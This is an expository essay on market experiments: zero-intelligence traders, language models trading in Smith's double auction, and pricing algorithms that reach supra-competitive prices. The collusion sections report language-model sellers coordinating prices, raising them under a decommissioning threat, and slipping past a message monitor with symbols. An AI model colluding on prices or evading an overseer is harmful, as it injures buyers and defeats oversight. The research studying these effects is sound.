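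Average returns are especially hard to estimate. Suppose two unrelated assets return 0.7% and 0.5% a month on average, each with a monthly standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After ten years, the difference between their observed averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/120), or about 0.65 points, which is about three times the true difference. An investor who picked the asset with the better record would be wrong about 38% of the time. With 250 years of data, the investor would still be wrong about 6% of the time.

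In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. They judged each portfolio on returns it had not been fitted to, using the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the average return above a safe interest rate by the variability of that excess return. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division. They calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50.

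In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued that this test was unfair to optimisation, because the optimised portfolios did badly only when models took their expected returns from short stretches of recent data. They found that optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones when the models used longer records or simple, plausible assumptions about returns. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that the method matters less than how well an investor can estimate returns.

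Equal division also lets whoever draws up the list of assets decide, in effect, how much risk the investor takes. If an employer's pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, the rule puts 80% of a worker's savings into shares. If the plan offers one share fund and four bond funds, the rule puts 20% into shares.

### Who picks the rule?

Take-the-best does well when a few cues carry most of the information or data are scarce, and equal division does well when returns are hard to predict. In other settings both can fail badly. Critics therefore object that simple rules still require intelligence, because someone or something has to recognise the setting and choose the rule that fits it. That choice may be as hard as the calculation the rule was supposed to replace.

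Even using a single rule takes preparation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein first tested the take-the-best rule on 83 German cities with nine cues. The cities form 83 × 82/2 = 3,403 pairs, so ranking the cues by validity means checking 3,403 × 9 = 30,627 cases. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson raised this objection in 2002. In 2018 Maria Otworowska and colleagues extended it to whole collections of rules. They proved that fitting such a collection to an environment is, in general, a problem no known method can solve in a realistic time, though it becomes manageable under certain restrictions.

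Gigerenzer's group replies that people don't have to do this work themselves or do it perfectly. Evolution may have supplied some rules, and people can copy others from their parents, teachers and colleagues. A rough order of cues may be good enough. Martignon and Hoffrage tried all 362,880 possible orders of the nine cues on the German cities. The best order gave 75.8% correct answers, and ordering the cues by validity gave 74.2%. The average over all orders was about 70%.

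The group's other reply is that people learn from results which rule to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found in 2006 that people who received feedback gradually moved towards whichever rule earned more, either "take the best" or weighing all the cues. They described this as ordinary reinforcement, in which a person repeats what has worked.

Traders can choose their strategies in a similar way. In Posada and López-Paredes (2008), *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, programs in a double auction chose among the ZIP strategy, the belief-based strategy and a parasitic strategy, which only accepts other traders' offers. The parasitic strategy can earn more than the other two, but if everyone adopts it, nobody makes an offer and trading stops. No fixed choice is therefore best, because a strategy's success depends on how many others use it.

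Some of the programs imitated whichever strategy had the highest average profit in the last period. Others used a method that the researchers named after the take-the-best heuristic, although it compares profits instead of cues. A program kept its strategy as long as its own profit held up. Otherwise, it used its own past trades to estimate which strategy would have earned the most, and switched to that one. With this method, prices converged in all three environments tested, and efficiency was higher than with imitation. The method also needed less information, because the programs did not have to know each other's profits.

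These results partly answer the objection, because simple learning can sometimes select a rule without a clever chooser. But the critics are right that some of the credit belongs to the learning, or to whatever process made the rule available. Simon's organism has good enough eyes and a large enough stomach for its maze, and the formula doesn't explain how it got them.

### Markets as constraints and as scaffolding

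Philosophers have drawn two different lessons from this for economics. In 1994 Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued that rational choice theory best explains people's behavior where their surroundings leave them little choice, even though one would expect it to work best where they are free to deliberate. A firm in a competitive industry that ignores its profits goes out of business, so economists can predict how the surviving firms behave without knowing what their managers think. Consumers who spend their money foolishly don't disappear in the same way, and the theory explains their behavior less well. Satz and Ferejohn drew a similar contrast between the parties competing in elections, whose behavior the theory explains better, and voters.

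On this view, a statement such as "the firm wants to maximise profit" describes the firm's situation, not anyone's psychology. Daniel Hausman objected in 1995 that such explanations still depend on psychology, because competition affects what a manager does only if the manager notices falling sales, believes that a lower price would help and prefers to stay in business.

The experiments with random bidders support Satz and Ferejohn on prediction but also create a difficulty for them. If market rules and a ban on losses are enough for high efficiency, then rational choice theory correctly predicts the outcome in a market whose agents have no preferences or beliefs, and it is odd to say that the theory *explains* that outcome. Sunder gives a physical example of an effect that comes from structure. Many of the bright colours of birds come from the way tiny fibres in the feathers scatter light,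 and not from pigment, so a crushed feather turns brown or grey.

Experiments with asset bubbles also limit the claim. The traders faced strict rules and open competition, yet prices rose far above the fundamental value. Constraints make the theory accurate only if they penalize the particular mistake that would make it wrong. In these experiments, many traders could overpay without losing money because they could resell the asset.

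In 1997 Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, built on Satz and Ferejohn's argument by describing institutions as *scaffolding* for thought. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper only has to multiply single digits and remember to carry, because the page holds the intermediate results in their proper columns. Clark argued that firms, markets and established procedures support economic decisions in the same way. In a competitive market, where the scaffolding is strong, the institution largely determines the outcome and the details of individual thinking matter little. People's habits and biases have more influence where the scaffolding is weak.

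Scaffolding can add abilities as well as remove options. The open outcry in Smith's classroom gave each student information that would otherwise have taken effort to collect and remember, without forbidding any trade that Chamberlin had allowed. Satz and Ferejohn's account is about constraint, so it is less useful for explaining this benefit.

Clark later developed the idea with David Chalmers into the 1998 theory of the *extended mind*, which holds that a notebook a person constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind. Miłkowski notes that Simon's ant became a classic example for philosophers who hold this view, even though Simon is usually associated with models of what goes on inside the head. The ant is an imperfect comparison for a trader because people made the rules of markets, perhaps with a good deal of thought, while nobody arranged the pebbles to help ants get home.

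### Vernon Smith's two kinds of rationality

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Vernon Smith asked where such rules come from. He used the term *constructivist rationality* for the deliberate use of reason to work out a decision or design an institution. An economist does this when deriving an equilibrium from assumptions about optimising traders, as does a government when planning an airline network. He used *ecological rationality* for the order that emerges in practices and institutions through trial, error and selection, without anyone designing the whole.

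One of his examples was the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s. Economists had argued for it on constructivist grounds and had good reasons to expect benefits, but they did not foresee that airlines would reorganise their routes around large hubs where passengers change planes. The hubs emerged from competition between airlines after the rules changed.

Smith took the term from Gigerenzer's group, which uses it to describe how well a person's rule of thumb fits a task, and applied it to how well a set of market rules fits the people who trade under it and what they know. His main case is the double auction, versions of which traders were using long before economists could explain why it worked.

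The two kinds of rationality work together in Smith's experiments. He needed constructivist reasoning to set up the markets and calculate the equilibrium. Experimenters can also design a new institution by reasoning and then change it when people trade under it in unexpected ways.

Smith's account is less persuasive if it means that institutions survive because they work well for everyone. LiCalzi and colleagues found that several rules for cancelling offers were about equally efficient but gave traders different degrees of protection. Selection for efficiency alone would not favour any of these rules. An exchange may end up with the rule that benefits the traders who can bring in the most business.

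## Language models trading in Smith's auction

Human traders developed the double auction for their own use, and its rules may suit people better than other kinds of traders. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* by repeating Smith's test 1, replacing the students with language models, which are programs that produce text in response to written instructions.

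### The rules and the results

The market had the same 11 buyers, 11 sellers, values and costs as test 1, so theory again predicted six trades at $2.00. All 22 traders in a session ran on the same model. Each session had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the computer randomly picked a trader who had not yet traded in that round. The trader saw the best bid, the best ask and the record of earlier offers, and could name a price or do nothing.

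As in Gode and Sunder's market, traders had to improve on the best bid or ask, and each trade took place at the earlier of the two prices. The researchers ran ten sessions with each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, α is Smith's coefficient of convergence, which is lower when prices are closer to the prediction.

| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | α, round 5 |
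|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6 |
| Smith's students | not known | 100% | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5 |

Only the GPT-5.4 mini markets moved towards equilibrium as the students' market had. Their prices in the last round were still about as far from the prediction as the students' prices had been in the first round.

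The instructions told traders never to buy above their value or sell below their cost, but the exchange software would have accepted offers that broke this no-loss constraint. The constraint was therefore part of the traders' behavior, as Gjerstad and Shachat say it is in ordinary markets.

### One cent at a time

The instructions told each trader to maximise its profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of missing a trade. Most offers improved on the best price by exactly one cent. An offer like this keeps almost all the potential profit, but the next trader can beat it by another cent.

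Suppose the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50. In one-cent steps, the two sides need about 100 offers to meet. Some of the 22 traders cannot improve on these prices without risking a loss. Even if all the others improved on them at every turn, the first trade would take about 170 turns, more than half the round.

A buyer with a value of $3.25 could end the wait by paying $2.50 and earning 75 cents. A ZI-C buyer with the same value would bid at random between zero and $3.25, so 23% of its bids would be high enough to buy at once. Another 31% would fall inside the gap and narrow it by 50 cents on average. If all 22 traders bid at random and prices could go up to $4.00, a trade would typically take fewer than 20 turns.

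Struski and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask had almost closed, so many rounds ended with profitable trades still available. Among GPT-5.4 mini traders, over 90% of improved asks were just one cent lower, but nearly 40% of improved bids were more than 25 cents higher, so the buyers closed most of the gap.

Small steps also remove the advantage that high-value buyers have among random bidders. When everyone moves by one cent, a buyer with a value of $2.25 is as likely to make the next bid as one with a value of $3.25, until the price reaches $2.25. If trades went to buyers and sellers picked at random from the six of each who trade at equilibrium, average efficiency would equal the number of trades divided by six. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, efficiency was within nine percentage points of this figure in every round,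 so the traders with the most to gain seem to have had little priority.

Gemini traders' average number of trades fell from 5.4 in the first round to 3.3 in the fourth, even though they accepted gaps of about 50 cents, roughly twice as wide as those GPT-5.4 mini buyers accepted. One-cent steps therefore don't fully explain the decline in trading.

### Did better reasoning make the market worse?

The smallest model produced the most efficient market, and random bidders had done well in earlier double auctions, but these results don't establish that intelligence harms markets. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best but did not draw this conclusion, because they had not designed the study to compare model sizes. Three models are too few for such a comparison, and GPT-5.4 may differ from GPT-5.4 mini in more than size.

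The turn limit also matters because, as the researchers acknowledge, GPT-5.4 traders might have made more trades with more time. They argue that a slow market still wastes surplus until it reaches equilibrium. That is reasonable, but the instructions mentioned a limit on orders without saying what it was, so traders could not judge how long they could wait.

GPT-5.4's behaviour also wasn't a good way to maximise profit. A trader who waits until the round ends earns nothing. After one side made the first offer of a session, the first GPT-5.4 trader to respond from the other side nearly always offered its own value or cost, which left it no profit. These traders were poor at pursuing their own interests, so their results don't show that competent self-interested traders harm a market.

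The most important missing evidence is a test of random bidders under the same rules as the language models. LiCalzi and colleagues' random bidders matched the 91% that GPT-5.4 mini reached in its last round, but they traded in larger markets that cancelled all offers after each trade.

An earlier attempt at test 1 also suggests that the turn limit mattered. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) used ChatGPT-4 and ended a period only after three final calls had brought no new prices. The traders made the predicted six trades in four of the five periods and five trades in the other. The coefficients of convergence for the five periods were, in order, 4.2, 20.0, 11.3, 11.8 and 2.7. Jia and Yuan concluded that language models could not reach equilibrium because they did not learn from earlier periods. However, five periods are too few to distinguish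 a lack of learning from chance, and prices in the first and last periods were closer to the prediction than those of Smith's students.

### The same models under other rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed the trading rules while keeping the models, values and costs the same. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each model traded in ten markets of five periods under each of five sets of rules. The table gives the efficiency, in percent, for three of these sets of rules.

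| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits one price, then the exchange matches them | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction with one turn each | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bargaining in random pairs, with one price each | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 was more efficient than GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules, which is evidence against the idea that stronger models make worse traders. In this double auction, each trader had only one turn per period, so nobody could raise a bid one cent at a time. The exchange also enforced the no-loss constraint by lowering any bid above the buyer's value and raising any ask below the seller's cost.

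Chupilkin did not test random bidders, but it is easy to calculate how they would do when bargaining in pairs. If prices can go up to 100, a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c agree with probability

(v − c)² / [2v(100 − c)].

For the most profitable pair, with a value of 100 and a cost of 30, this is only 35%. Random bidders would realise about 18% of the surplus, averaged over all possible pairings. Even if everyone named their true value or cost, traders could average at most 84%, because some pairs would be badly matched. All four language models did much better than random bidders. Choosing a price sensibly therefore matters much more when traders cannot try again.

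The 2026 survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* infers from Gode and Sunder's results that market structure determines outcomes more than the traders do, and expects structure to matter even more when the traders are software. Chupilkin's results support this only in part. Average efficiency ranged from 56% to 89% depending on the rules, but within the double auction alone it ranged from 35% to 89% depending on the model.

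### What happens when traders know too much

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The exchange rejected any price that risked a loss, then matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The researchers used 30 sets of buyers' values and sellers' costs.

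Gemini 3.1 Pro realised 97% of the surplus when traders knew how the others' values and costs ranked but not the actual numbers. The same version realised 58% to 83% in Struski and colleagues' market. The number of traders and the information they had also differed between the two markets, so the matching rule cannot explain the whole difference.

Efficiency fell for nine of the ten models when the traders learned everyone's exact values and costs. It fell from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7, and to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all the profitable pairs had traded, they would have realised over 99% of the surplus, but many pairs failed to trade because the traders asked for too much. For example, a buyer with a value of 80 and a seller with a cost of 40 can share a gain of 40. If each tries to keep three quarters of it, the buyer bids 50, the seller asks 70, and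 they don't trade.

Smith's students knew only their own cards, which may have helped their market by making it harder to calculate how much the other side would concede. This explanation is untested for people in his auction. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at a low reasoning setting, so their experiment also doesn't show that too much reasoning caused the problem.

A separate bargaining experiment in the same study shows why it matters whether the software or the trader enforces the no-loss constraint. In 13 of 270 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price at which it would lose money, and the software blocked the deal. In 11 of these cases, the model recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation.

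### Random bidders in an energy market

Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, did include random bidders. They simulated ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. The grid sold power for 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and bought it for 10 cents, so any price in between benefited both buyers and sellers. In each of 100 rounds, every household submitted one price, and the exchange set a single price for everyone who traded.

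The researchers compared bidders that chose random prices between 10 and 20 cents with GPT-5 mini and a *bandit* algorithm. The bandit usually repeats the price with the highest average earnings so far and occasionally tries another. GPT-5 mini traded the most electricity for roughly the first 40 rounds, and then the bandit caught up. The random bidders traded less than both.

This is to be expected when traders have only one chance per round. A trade needs a bid from the upper half of the 20 prices and an ask from the lower half. On average, only five of the ten random bids are in the upper half, so if all households trade equal amounts, half of the possible trades are lost.

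The language models did less well on price. The theoretical equilibrium price was 15 cents, but GPT-5 mini's price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. This raised the sellers' share of the gains from 40% to 80%, with little effect on the amount traded. Lotfi and colleagues think the price rose because sellers saw earlier prices and asked for more, and buyers accepted because the grid was still more expensive. The bandit's price settled at about 16.5 cents.

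The researchers then raised both grid prices by 7 cents and put all three kinds of bidder in the same market, without retraining the bandit. The bandit now did worse than the random bidders because it still favoured prices that had worked before. GPT-5 mini was hardly affected, but its instructions included the new grid prices and the random bidders drew from the new range, so only the bandit lacked this information.

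Comparisons with other simple programs have also had mixed results. *BLAST* (2026) compared language models with a trader that followed fixed rules in simulated auctions of radio spectrum. When the winner paid the second-highest bid, the language models were more efficient in one scenario (65% versus 55%) and less efficient in the other (71% versus 75%).

### Marketplaces where goods and tastes differ

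Every unit in Smith's auction is identical, so a buyer needs to know only the price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers looking for a restaurant with particular dishes and amenities, such as parking. Most of the models tested served customers better than a random choice among restaurants with the right dishes. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

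With an ordinary search, however, longer lists of results made the outcome worse. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, whatever its quality.

Efficiency is harder to measure when people trade real goods, because no experimenter assigns the goods' values. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets with two models, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. These results show an advantage for individuals, but they don't establish that the market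 was more efficient, because the better prices came at the other traders' expense and some of the extra deals may have replaced deals that Haiku would have made.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees exchanged books through AI agents. The employees also ranked ten of the books separately, so that the company could test how well the agents understood their tastes. After a five-minute chat with their owners, agents ranked the same books and agreed with them on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about what their owners wanted to read.

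## Pricing algorithms that reach high prices without agreeing to

Experiments with random bidders raised the question of whether traders' intelligence is what makes a market efficient. Pricing software raises a similar question about a harmful outcome. If two shops let software set their prices, it may, without any strategy, lead both to charge far more than competitors normally would, so that they look like a cartel.

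### Two sellers and a threat

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar but not identical products, each costing 1 per unit to supply. Their demand formula gives these profits per 100 potential customers:

| Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
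| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Economists call this price the *Bertrand–Nash price* and use it as the competitive benchmark when there are few sellers, although it is well above cost. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 for each.

Two separate sellers would also earn more at 1.92 than at 1.47, but each has a reason to undercut the other. If B charges 1.92, A does best in the short run by charging 1.66, which raises its profit by about 7. B then has a reason to cut its price, and the undercutting continues until both are back at 1.47.

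A threat can prevent this. Suppose each seller responds to a price cut by charging 1.47 for one period. A seller that cuts its price then gains about 7 at first but loses about 11 in the next period, so cutting pays only if the seller cares little about the future. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high in this way without communicating. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Other researchers use it for any price above the competitive level that algorithms reach by themselves.

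### How the software learned to set prices

Each seller in the simulation used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program could choose from 15 prices and remembered the two prices from the previous period. It kept a score for each price it could charge after each of the 225 possible pairs, or 3,375 scores in all. A score estimates the total profit from that choice onwards, with each period's profit counting 95% as much as the one before. In every period, the program:

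1. looks up the two prices from the previous period;
2. charges the price with the highest score for that pair, or sometimes a random price;
3. observes its profit and its rival's price;
4. updates the score of the price it charged.

The update rule is

new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit + δ · best score for the new pair of prices),

where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next period, here 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15, the old score is 600, the profit is 30 and the best score for the new pair is 620. The program then moves the score 15% of the way from 600 to 30 + 0.95 × 620 = 619, which gives about 603.

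The programs needed to choose some prices at random because they could learn what a price earned only by trying it. In the main version, every price was random at first. The chance of a random price fell to about 14% after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million. The programs were given no information about demand and could not communicate.

### The price war after a forced cut

Calvano and colleagues measured the *profit gain*, where 0% means the competitive profit and 100% means the monopoly profit. It averaged about 85% in the main version, and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

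High profits alone did not prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly and missed profitable price cuts. The researchers therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

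The programs' responses also looked like punishment. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both programs' prices fell below the forced price before recovering, which would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their usual level.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make threats work. Programs with no memory of past prices charged close to the competitive price. When δ was 0.35 instead of 0.95, which made future profits matter much less, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could have arisen because none of the 15 available prices was exactly the competitive price.

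Together, these tests are strong evidence that learned punishment kept prices high in the simulations. They don't show that the programs understood what a threat is. Much of what the programs had learned worked only with the rival they had trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering.

It is less clear that this would happen in real markets, because the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over timescales too long to matter to a firm.

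### High prices without a strategy

Too little exploration can also keep prices high. Suppose a program without memory tries a price of 1.66 while its rival happens to charge 1.47, and earns about 20. Later, both programs charge 1.92 and earn about 34 each. The program's score for 1.66 is still low, so it doesn't try that price again, even though it would now earn 41. If the rival's score is out of date in the same way, both programs earn monopoly profits without any threat to retaliate against a price cut.

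Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated a small number of algorithms that bought and sold a storable good, in this case electricity in batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that this could result from poor exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs choosing how much to produce restricted their output, which raises prices. Programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted it even more, although they could neither punish a rival nor anticipate punishment.

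*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, because they never learn what they would earn by undercutting their rivals. It also distinguishes *genuine* collusion, sustained by rewards and punishments, from *spurious* collusion, in which algorithms merely fail to find a profitable price cut.

Firms can make a similar mistake with simpler software. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales while ignoring their rivals. If two of these firms raise prices at about the same time, each loses few customers to the other and may conclude that customers hardly care about price. The paper proves that prices end up above the competitive level if the firms' early, random prices are similar enough.

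### "Artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity"

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both mechanisms in a simulated financial market. Two Q-learning programs knew an asset's true value and traded on it. Heavy trading moved the price towards that value and left less profit, so the programs could earn more if both traded cautiously. Other traders placed random orders, which also moved the price.

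When there were few random orders, the last price showed whether someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously and to respond to heavy trading by trading heavily themselves. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". The programs earned about 75% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought, which put their profits only about 10% above the competitive level.

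With many random orders, the price no longer revealed what the other program had done, yet profits were still high. The researchers traced this to a bias in learning, which they call "artificial stupidity", that over time makes the programs score heavy trading too low. Random orders sometimes push the price against a program that has just traded heavily, causing a large loss. The program then lowers its score for heavy trading and stops trying it, so it never corrects the error. A lucky gain makes the score too high, but the program then repeats the trade and corrects the score.

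Both mechanisms produce high profits, so profits alone cannot distinguish them. Changing the programs or the market can:

| Change | If punishment sustains the profits | If biased learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Force one program to trade heavily once | The other retaliates | The other does not react |
| Remove the last price from the programs' memory | The extra profit disappears | The extra profit should remain |
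| Make the programs care less about the future | The extra profit falls | Little changes |
| Add more random orders | The extra profit falls | The extra profit rises |

In the market with few random orders, removing the last price from memory reduced the profit gain to zero. In the market with many random orders, the second program did not react to the forced trade, even though the trade had cost it money.

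Another test is to make the algorithms explore more, but the results are harder to interpret. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough. That would fit the poor-exploration explanation, but constant random price cuts could also prevent collusion by disrupting a system of punishments. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, which is evidence against poor exploration as the main cause of high prices there.

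### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The models could not communicate, but they saw past prices and left notes for themselves. They reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, far fewer than Q-learning needs.

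The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were high with both sets, but the first led to higher prices and nearly monopoly-level profits. In a later version of the study (August 2026), the researchers report that their results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

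To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the sessions and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The contents of the notes therefore affected prices, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' original plans mentioned price wars.

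The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. When its rival's previous price had been 1.00 lower, a model charged about 0.10 less with the first set of instructions and only 0.02 less with the second. This fits mild punishment, but a seller that partly copies its rival's prices would behave the same way. Forcing one model to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning, would be a more direct test.

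High prices are evidence of collusion only if the same sellers would otherwise have charged the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues checked this by removing their programs' memory. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best of the models they tested as monopolists, but a model that can find the monopoly price may still fail to find the competitive one. Language models often missed the equilibrium price in Smith's auction. Some prices in the GPT-4 sessions were above the monopoly level, which would be a mistake even for a perfect cartel.

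### Sellers who can talk to each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether communication helps language models collude. GPT-4.1 ran five sellers, each with a cost of 80, and five buyers, each with a value of 100, who traded for 30 rounds. The sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten.

| | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
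|---|---|---|
| With messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Without messages | 87.71 | 613 |

Another language model rated the sellers' written reasoning, and its ratings showed more attempts to coordinate when sellers could send messages. But the difference in prices was small compared with the variation between sessions, and the sellers who could send messages earned less on average. If profit per trade was close to the average price minus cost, they made roughly 43 of a possible 150 trades, while the others made roughly 79. The sellers who could send messages seem to have asked for more than buyers would pay.

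The researchers used 90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between 80 and 100, so an average of 90.52 doesn't show that the sellers kept the price above the competitive level.

Sellers raised prices much more when their instructions included a message from the company's chief executive threatening to decommission them if they did not keep healthy profit margins. The average price rose to 96.26, but total profit was only 378. Each seller had its own reason to hold out for a high price, so the increase alone is not evidence of coordination.

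### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Dou and colleagues found that larger extra profits made prices less accurate, whether the profits came from punishing price cuts or from biased learning. The harm may be similar, but a remedy for one mechanism can fail against the other. Hiding recent prices from sellers should make punishment harder, because a program cannot respond to a price cut it doesn't detect. Making prices noisier also hides what rivals have done, but it can increase the profits that come from biased learning.

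If poor learning is the cause, regulators would need to change how the programs learn. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could improve the outcome by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening during learning. Firms that misjudge demand because they ignore rivals could include rivals' prices in their estimates.

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and neither mechanism requires one. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of its market, which they cannot do with a human manager. The forced price cut would be an obvious test.

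Blocking communication between firms will not always prevent coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models divided a market without communicating directly. It studies public rules as a way to govern such behaviour.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested monitoring. An overseer read the sellers' messages and could punish collusion by limiting them to five characters. The average price fell from 90.52 to 86.24, although some sellers still tried to coordinate by sending symbols such as a downward arrow. Monitoring made little difference when the sellers' instructions also included the chief executive's threat. The average price was then 96.16, almost the same as with the threat alone.

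## AI systems in which search and selection surround the model

Gode and Sunder's ZI-C traders named random prices, and the double auction turned compatible bids and asks into trades. Similarly, in some AI systems, a language model proposes answers or programs, and ordinary software tests them and keeps the best. People often credit the model with such a system's discoveries, although testing and selection may account for much of the result.

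### Many tries and a checker

The simplest such system asks a model the same question many times and checks every answer. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.02, the tries are independent, and the checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

With one try, the model would succeed 2% of the time. The checker alone would never succeed, because it produces no answers. The other 96 percentage points of the system's 98% success rate require both many tries and a checker.

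Without a checker, one could pick the most common of the 200 answers, but this usually fails when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers per maths problem and found many problems that the model solved only occasionally.

Filtering also works only if the model sometimes produces a correct answer. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 200 tries have about a 0.02% chance of producing even one correct answer. A model's average success rate can hide this limit. Suppose the model has a 0.04 chance per try of solving each problem in half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 0.02, but 200 tries per problem will solve only about half the set.

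Random bids often lead to trades. A ZI-C buyer with a value of 10 bids at random between 0 and 10, so about half its bids would meet an ask of 5. Random programs, however, are almost never useful. A keyboard's 95 printable characters can form about 10^395 different texts of 200 characters. Even if 10^100 of them solved a problem, a random text would have only one chance in 10^295 of being one of them. A language model trained on human code makes proposals good enough for a filter to select from.

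### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Suppose the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the system returns the first answer that passes. Each try produces an accepted right answer with probability 0.02 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The returned answer is therefore right with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0098), or about 67%. Allowing more tries doesn't improve this probability.

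| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Returned answer is right, if 2% of tries succeed | Returned answer is right, if 0.2% of tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% |
| 5% | 29% | 4% |

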